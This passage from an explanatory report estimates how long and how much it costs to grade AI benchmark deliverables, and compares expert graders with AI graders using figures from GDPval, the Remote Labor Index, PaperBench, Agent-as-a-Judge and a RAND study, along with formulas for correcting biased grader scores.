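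where the odds are q/(1 − q) for a probability q. The average search is shorter than V, because some searches end early:

average time = (1 − q)V + qκ(1 − e^(−V/κ)).

In Lijo's example, finding a fault takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it means a loss of 600 minutes. Checking is no longer worth the time once the chance of a fault falls to about 0.85%. These numbers give the following search times.

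| Share of drafts with a fault | Average search (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 5.8 |
| 90% | 8.0 |
| 60% | 13.3 |
| 35% | 15.2 |
| 10% | 12.0 |
| 2% | 4.3 |

Searches take longest when the drafts are a mix of good and bad. When nearly every draft is bad, the worker soon finds a fault, and when nearly every draft is good, a long search isn't worth it. The index's 2025 results, with over 98% of deliverables failing, belong at the top of the table. Claude Fable 5.2's failure rate of about 59% is close to the rate in the third row, where a search takes more than twice as long.

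The model's exact minutes aren't literal estimates for benchmark grading, because the model leaves out the time needed to read the brief and because graders follow instructions instead of weighing the cost of a missed fault. Graders may also keep checking just as thoroughly as the work improves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI drafts for 24 cases about as good as their own reports, but they didn't report significant time savings because they remained responsible for the reports and had to verify them in full.

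How much a reviewer checks also depends on how good they expect the work to be. Lijo had an AI model check the figures in AI-written briefs against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer the writer's true error rate, it missed no errors. When Lijo told it a tenth of that rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and missed an error in 22.5% of the briefs. People may react less sharply, but a human grader who has just seen a series of good deliverables could easily check less too.

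*EnterpriseVal* (2026), a study of AI in companies, covers work closer to professional deliverables. It estimates the hours needed to produce the same written procedures by hand and with two versions of an AI system. The seven documents with all three estimates averaged 25.0 hours by hand, 10.4 with the first version and 2.9 with the second. If the second version wrote better drafts, their quality greatly reduced the time needed. But the hours with AI probably include correcting the drafts as well as judging them, so they overstate grading time and perhaps also the effect of quality on it.

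### How much a grader has to read

Studies of fact-checking show more directly that reading background material takes time. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), people judged statements faster and about as well when they read a summary of the evidence instead of the full text. They also became faster with practice, which supports the idea that GDPval's first-time figure is higher than its overall average. Raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) took longer whenever they had extra material, and longest when they saw only search results. A bonus also slowed them down, so pay may explain some of the variation between projects.

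It is less clear that GDPval's graders had more to read than the index's. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, the median GDPval task has one source file and one deliverable file. The index's apartment project has 12 input files and requires more than 20 images and drawings. The type of file may matter more than the number, since a grader can take in a picture at a glance but has to work through a contract or a spreadsheet. Neither project reports how long its graders spent reading before they began to judge.

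### Small ratios and large totals

GDPval's nine comparisons per task, at 109 minutes each, would take 243% as long as the task itself. The index's three verdicts per project take 2.0% of production time. As a share of production time, GDPval's grading is therefore 41 times the index's for one grader and more than 120 times for all the grading on a task or project.

Even at a ratio of 0.66%, grading takes many hours when there are many systems to test. Grading all 15 entries on the Scale Labs leaderboard at 137 hours each would take about 2,050 hours, roughly as much as GDPval needed for one model at an hour per comparison. If the index had collected three samples of each project, the total would have passed 6,000 hours, close to the 6,900 hours that freelancers would need to produce all 240 projects at the average production time.

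If the index consisted of two-hour projects and verdicts still took 11.4 minutes, its ratio of grading time to production time would rise to nearly 10%, but the cost of grading would stay the same. The minutes per verdict and the number of verdicts are therefore more useful than the ratio for budgeting an evaluation.

### Do longer tasks need proportionally less grading?

The ratio of grading time to production time doesn't fall consistently as tasks get longer, although GDPval's tasks are shorter than the index's projects and have a much higher ratio. In order of production time, the ratios are 27% at 6.7 hours, 0.66% at 28.9 hours, 25% at 48 hours and 0.85% at 103 hours. Leaving out PaperBench, whose grading time is assumed, makes the decline look steeper, but the ratio still rises slightly between the last two projects.

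Comparing the projects in pairs shows how little they reveal about length. Suppose grading time G depends on production time H according to

G = aHᵇ,

where a and b are constants. The ratio G/H stays the same if b is 1 and falls with length if b is less than 1. If b is 0, every deliverable takes the same time to grade.

For GDPval and the index, b is −1.5. A negative value means that longer work takes less time to grade, which is implausible as an effect of length alone. GDPval and PaperBench give 0.96, so the ratio of grading time to production time would barely change with length. The index and Si and colleagues' study give 1.2, so the ratio would rise. Estimates that disagree this much must mostly reflect differences between the projects other than length.

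The ratio of grading time to production time should still fall somewhat as tasks get longer, because a grader has to read the request however small the task is. If this takes 20 minutes and the rest of the grading takes 5% of production time, the ratio falls from 22% for a two-hour task to 6.7% for a 20-hour task, but only to 5.2% for a 200-hour task.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives a theoretical argument against a continuing decline in the ratio of grading time to production time. In its model, an AI's chance of completing a task without error shrinks exponentially with the task's length, and the number of human checks needed grows in proportion to length. For example, an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, so keeping at least those odds between checks takes about ten checks for 690 steps. If each check takes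 the same time, the ratio doesn't fall as tasks get longer.

*Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on research with AI, argues that the length of an output is a poor guide to how long it takes to evaluate. The time also depends on the novelty of the work, the available evidence, the reviewer's expertise and the consequences of a mistake. A short proof can take days to check, while a reviewer may need to check only a sample of the entries in a long, routine catalogue.

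The table compares *EnterpriseVal*'s estimates for its ten documents, grouped by how long they would take to write by hand.

| Time by hand | Documents | Average time with the first AI version | Share of time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 hours | 2 | 3 hours | 18% |
| 25 hours | 3 | 11 hours | 44% |
| 33 hours | 5 | 14 hours | 42% |

The share doesn't fall with length here. But there are only ten documents, the times probably include corrections, and the estimates vary widely even among documents of the same length. The three 25-hour documents needed 3, 10 and 20 hours.

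### What a study of length would have to hold fixed

A fair test would compare short and long tasks of the same kind, such as financial forecasts that take an accountant 1, 4 or 16 hours. The same group of accountants would grade all of them, with the same instructions and no time limit. Each task would need a good version and one with a known fault, because graders can reject faulty work early. Otherwise, if quality declined on longer tasks, its effect on grading time could look like an effect of length.

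This problem would arise with GDPval's deliverables, since the models won less often on longer tasks, but it might matter less for the index, where success didn't fall with length. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), workers rated AI output on thousands of tasks using a single nine-point scale. The log-odds of usable output were 0.27 lower for tasks ten times as long, which would lower a success rate of 50% to about 43%. A study with this design could also compare rating times across task lengths, with relatively little interference from differences in output quality.

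Production and grading times would also need to be measured the same way. Ideally, a grading log would record the time spent reading, judging and writing the justification separately, much as *Joules-to-GDP* separates the stages of an expert's production time. The log could then show whether any decline in the ratio of grading time to production time comes from the fixed time needed to read the request or from graders inspecting long deliverables less thoroughly.

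Such a study could be small. If production times vary as much as GDPval's, and grading times for tasks of the same length typically differ by a factor of about two, 50 independent gradings would estimate b to within roughly 0.2. At two hours each, they would take 100 hours of expert time. OpenAI may not need new gradings, because it logged the GDPval reviews and recorded a production time for every task. Publishing the review times by task length and verdict would give a first estimate of b and show whether good work takes longer to grade.

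## Why projects turned to AI graders and what they gave up

Most of the benchmarks described above have an AI grader, even where people do the official grading. Projects use AI graders to save money, get results sooner, keep up with new models, let outsiders run the test, or make up for a shortage of qualified people.

### The reasons projects give

Price is the simplest reason. PaperBench's AI grader costs $66 per attempt, against the $1,200 that Starace and colleagues assume for an expert.

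Waiting time is a separate problem because hiring more graders shortens it only so far. In a 2024 experiment with software projects, three evaluators spent a total of 86.5 hours on grading that an AI agent finished in about two hours. The evaluators averaged nearly 29 hours each, so the grading would take most of a working week even if they worked at the same time.

The cost also recurs, because graders have to judge each new model's work. As scoring new models became more expensive, the Center for AI Safety was tempted to replace the Remote Labor Index's human graders.

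Outside access was the reason Patwardhan and colleagues made GDPval's AI grader public, since a university group usually can't hire experts in 44 occupations.

Sometimes qualified people are scarce at any price. Dev and colleagues note that expert-made datasets tend to be small, citing one with 48 biology questions. An AI grader helps less with this problem than with the others, because someone qualified still has to check its grades. For an unpublished research question, only a handful of people may be able to do that.

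### What experts and AI models cost

In October 2026, recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers to help train AI models, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). This work includes grading as well as other tasks.

Most experts are offered less. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects advertised rates from the job boards of companies that hire experts for AI developers. The table shows the highest and lowest median hourly rates in early December 2026.

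| Field | Highest company median | Lowest company median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of the gap probably comes from companies hiring in different countries and at different levels of seniority. For benchmark work, AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* shows Mercor offering a geophysicist $80 to $90 an hour to design and review tests of AI models.

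GDPval estimates that a 109-minute expert review costs $86, which assumes about $47 an hour. The same review would cost $218 at $120 an hour and $727 at $400 an hour. Spending 2,000 hours grading one model would cost $240,000 at $120 an hour.

The price of AI at a given level of ability has fallen quickly. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. For other levels of performance, the annual decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell more slowly, by about 3.2-fold per year. Even at that rate, a $66 grading would cost about $20 after one year and $6 after two, with no loss of accuracy.

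The actual bill may fall more slowly, because projects have good reason to switch to better graders. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains that on many tasks models are more accurate when they reason for longer. A project that wants the most accurate grader will therefore spend some of the saving on longer reasoning.

### Three experts and an AI agent grade the same software

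*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) was an early direct comparison of human and AI graders. The researchers, from Meta and the Saudi university KAUST, had three AI systems attempt 55 small programming tasks, such as writing a script that hides text in images. The tasks had 365 requirements in total, so the graders had to make 1,095 decisions, one per requirement for each system.

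Three experts first marked all of them independently, which took 58 hours, or about a minute per mark. Any two experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the marks, so the three spent another 28.5 hours debating until they reached a consensus. At the $15 an hour that Zhuge and colleagues assume, the 86.5 hours would cost $1,297.50. The AI agent took 118 minutes and cost $30.58, about 2% of the human time and cost.

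The assumed wage is too low for an expert in AI. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $50 an hour for all kinds of AI training work. At that rate, the experts would cost $4,325.

However, the 2% figure compares one AI grader with three experts and a long debate. It is fairer to compare the AI grader with one expert, because the two were about equally accurate. One expert's share of the first round took about 19 hours, or $290 at $15 an hour, and the AI grader needed about a tenth of that time and money. The table shows how often each grader matched the consensus, with a column for each of the three AI systems whose work they graded.

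| Grader | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model without an agent's tools | 84% | 65% | 60% |
| AI agent | 89% | 84% | 90% |
| Average single expert | 89% | 85% | 86% |
| Best single expert | 93% | 91% | 90% |
| Majority of the three experts | 95% | 94% | 94% |

A grader that failed every requirement would have matched the consensus 78%, 55% and 57% of the time, so the agent was clearly doing more than failing everything. The experts' rates are probably a little too high, because the same three people produced the consensus. The agent's rates may also be too high, because Zhuge and colleagues chose its components after trying different combinations on the same projects.

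The agent did better than the plain model mainly because it could find and open the right files. On OpenHands' work, it agreed with the consensus 65% of the time when it could only answer questions about the requirements. Agreement rose to 76% with a map of the project, to 82% when the agent could read files, and to 90% when it could locate the files relevant to each requirement. A memory of earlier verdicts made it less accurate, because one mistake led to others.

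These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the AI systems ran on GPT-4o and their programs had only hundreds of lines of code. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a review of AI grading, describes the grading agent as closer to the consensus than any individual expert. That is true only for OpenHands, by less than a percentage point. The best expert was more accurate than the agent on the other two systems.

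Later comparisons have had mixed results. In 2026, APEX-Accounting's AI grader was about as accurate as one expert, but the Remote Labor Index's was far too lenient with the newest models. The APEX-Accounting grader checked written criteria one at a time, while the Remote Labor Index grader had to operate professional software and make an overall judgment.

### RAND's comparison of five grading methods

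Dev and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, tested whether more elaborate methods make AI graders more accurate. They had five AI models grade four sets of text that experts had already scored: 235 school essays, 48 biology answers, 596 responses to harmful requests, and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software.

The simplest method, called single rubric, gives the model the whole rubric and the answer in one request. The others add steps:

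- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail, with an expert persona, decision rules and examples.
- List of items: the grader marks each item in a separate request, and a program adds up the points.
- Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into a tree of smaller, weighted criteria.
- Prompt optimisation: a program called DSPy searches for the instructions that produce the smallest errors on practice answers.

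The table gives the results for GPT-4.1. Each number is the average gap between the grader's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale, so 0.10 means a gap of one tenth of the scale.

| Method | Essays | Biology answers | Harmful requests | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.098 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.436 | 0.133 |
| List of items | not tested | 0.144 | not tested | 0.086 |
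| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | not tested | 0.235 | not tested |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.469 | 0.188 |

The single rubric did best on the harmful requests and the DNA orders. On the essays and biology answers, most methods were about equally accurate, given the margins of error.

Dev and colleagues think longer instructions sometimes added noise. They also suspect that prompt optimisation and criteria decomposition adapted too closely to the practice answers. An AI model had written those answers, which probably weren't similar enough to the real ones.

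Some of the worst results look more like malfunctions than bad judgment. With DSPy's instructions, four of the five models had the same average error on the DNA orders, 0.188. With metaprompting, four models had errors within 0.001 of each other on the harmful requests. Different models would be unlikely to make such similar errors if they judged each answer on its merits, so they may have given almost every answer the same score. The study is therefore good evidence that elaborate instructions can easily go wrong, but weaker evidence that they can't help.

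Extra steps did help some weaker models. Marking the biology answers item by item cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to apply many criteria at once.

These results are compatible with those of Zhuge and colleagues, whose agent became more accurate as they added components. The components that helped most gave the agent evidence it would otherwise have missed. In the RAND study, each request already contained the whole text, so the extra steps could only change how the model judged it.

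RAND also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts. Three administrative assistants each graded 47 essays in about five hours, which cost $300 per person at $60 an hour. GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in 10 seconds for 19 cents, and its scores were 3 percentage points closer to the experts' scores. Three research assistants each took about four hours to grade the biology answers, while GPT-4.1 took 16 seconds and was about as accurate.

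On this basis, Dev and colleagues recommend using AI graders to replace or assist nonexperts in large evaluations. The study doesn't measure how an AI grader compares with one more expert. The graded work was also much easier to judge than most professional deliverables. School students wrote the essays, and Mistral-7B, a small AI model, wrote the biology answers, so GPT-4.1 didn't have to find faults in work as good as its own.

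The cost estimates assume that expert scores already exist to check the AI grader against. If three biologists graded the 48 biology answers to produce those scores, working at the research assistants' pace for $100 an hour each, the work would take 12 hours in total and cost $1,200, compared with 16 cents for the AI grading itself.

### When the ranking is right but the scores are wrong

An AI grader can put systems in the right order and still give misleading scores. Let q be the share of a system's deliverables that are good. If the grader accepts a share r of the good ones and a share f of the bad ones, it reports a pass rate of

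rq + f(1 − q).

Suppose r is 90% and f is 10%. Systems with true pass rates of 10% and 40% would then get 18% and 42%. The order is correct, but the weaker system's score is nearly twice what it should be. A project that knows r and f can correct this by calculating

q = (reported rate − f) / (r − f).

This works only if r and f are the same for every system. Suppose 20% of an older system's deliverables are good and 15% of a newer one's, and the grader accepts 90% of the good work from both. If it accepts 3% of the older system's bad work but 12% of the newer one's, the grader's results would be 20.4% for the older system and 23.7% for the newer, which ranks the worse system higher. An error rate measured on last year's models can therefore be useless for this year's.

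On the Remote Labor Index, the AI grader accepted at most about 3% of the work that people rejected from older systems, but at least 12% of the work they rejected from GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's reported acceptance rate was 17.9% with the AI grader, while people accepted 6.25%. Correcting the grader's rate on the assumption that it accepts 3% of the work people reject and all the work they accept gives 15.4%, still about two and a half times the human rate.

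Errors that grow with newer models also exaggerate progress. From the four older systems to Claude Opus 4.8, the share of work accepted rose 2.5-fold when people graded it and about sixfold when the AI grader did. Someone who used the AI grader's scores to forecast automation would expect it much too soon.

### What each kind of grader does better

Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. In the experiment by Zhuge and colleagues, one expert's marks differed from the consensus on 24% of the requirements for GPT-Pilot. If a project keeps the same model, its AI grader can apply the same instructions to every system for years, while human graders get tired or leave. An AI grader can also grade every attempt, including thousands that no project would pay people to read. New models should make AI graders more accurate, although the work they judge will improve too.

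AI graders can also give feedback during a task. Zhuge and colleagues point out that a final pass or fail doesn't show where an agent went wrong. A grader that checks each step could help the agent correct its work or provide a signal for training. People would be far too slow for this.

One advantage of human graders is that different people tend to make different mistakes. The three experts each matched the consensus about 87% of the time on average, but their majority vote matched it 94% of the time. If each is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

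p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is 95% when p is 87%. The experts' mistakes were therefore close to independent, although their role in setting the consensus makes the vote look somewhat better than it was. Adding the second and third experts took about 39 hours. Three runs of one AI grader would be much cheaper but would correct fewer mistakes.

Experts can also notice problems that nobody thought to put in the instructions. Their written explanations in GDPval showed that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues then told the model to check its files more carefully, which raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. AI graders can also write explanations, but these leave out any faults the graders miss.

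A cheap AI grader with a small, stable bias is usually good enough for a developer choosing between two versions of a model, but people need to grade at least a sample of the work to support a claim that AI can do a certain percentage of freelance work.

### Combining AI graders with expert checks

None of the projects described above reports how many hours it saved by combining human and AI grading, but their figures allow some estimates.

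People can check only the work that the AI grader accepts. This suits a grader that is too lenient, because most of its mistakes will be among the deliverables it accepts. On the Remote Labor Index, the AI grader accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 deliverables. At 11.4 minutes per verdict, having three people check each of the 43 would take about 25 hours of their combined time, compared with 137 hours for all 240.

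The saving shrinks as models improve. If the AI grader accepted all of Claude Fable 5.2's 99 successful projects and 12% of the rest, people would have to spend 66 hours checking 116 deliverables. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that the AI grader never rejects good work and that good work takes no longer to check than bad.

Another option is for experts to grade a random sample while the AI grader grades everything. The project can then estimate the true pass rate as

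E + β(A − a),

where E is the experts' pass rate on the sample, A is the AI grader's pass rate on all deliverables, and a is the AI grader's pass rate on the sample. The weight β depends on how closely the two kinds of verdict are related. Survey statisticians call this a regression estimator.

Suppose the experts pass 40% of the sample, while the AI grader passes 50% of the sample but only 45% of all deliverables. The sample was probably better than average, so the estimate for all deliverables should be lower than 40%. With β at 0.8, it is 40 + 0.8 × (45 − 50), or 36%. If the AI grader is too lenient, both of its pass rates are too high, and subtracting one from the other largely cancels the error.

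This method reduces the number of expert grades needed for the same precision by a fraction of up to ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the experts' verdicts and the AI grader's. If the experts and the AI grader each pass half the work and agree on a fraction g of all the work, ρ is 2g − 1. The table applies these formulas to published agreement rates, ignoring ties.

| AI grader | Agreement with people | Largest reduction in expert grades |
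|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 65.7% | 10% |
| PaperBench | 83% | 44% |
| Zhuge and colleagues' agent | 87.6% | 57% |
| APEX-Accounting | 97.1% | 89% |

GDPval's AI grader would save only about 200 of the 2,000 hours that experts need to grade each model. APEX-Accounting's could do most of the grading, because it agrees with experts almost all the time. The saving is also smaller when few deliverables pass. For GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, the saving would be at most 31%, even if the AI grader accepted every deliverable that people accepted.

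Dev and colleagues advise developers to check AI graders against experts before using them. A benchmark that keeps testing new models needs to repeat this check with a fresh sample of each important model's work.
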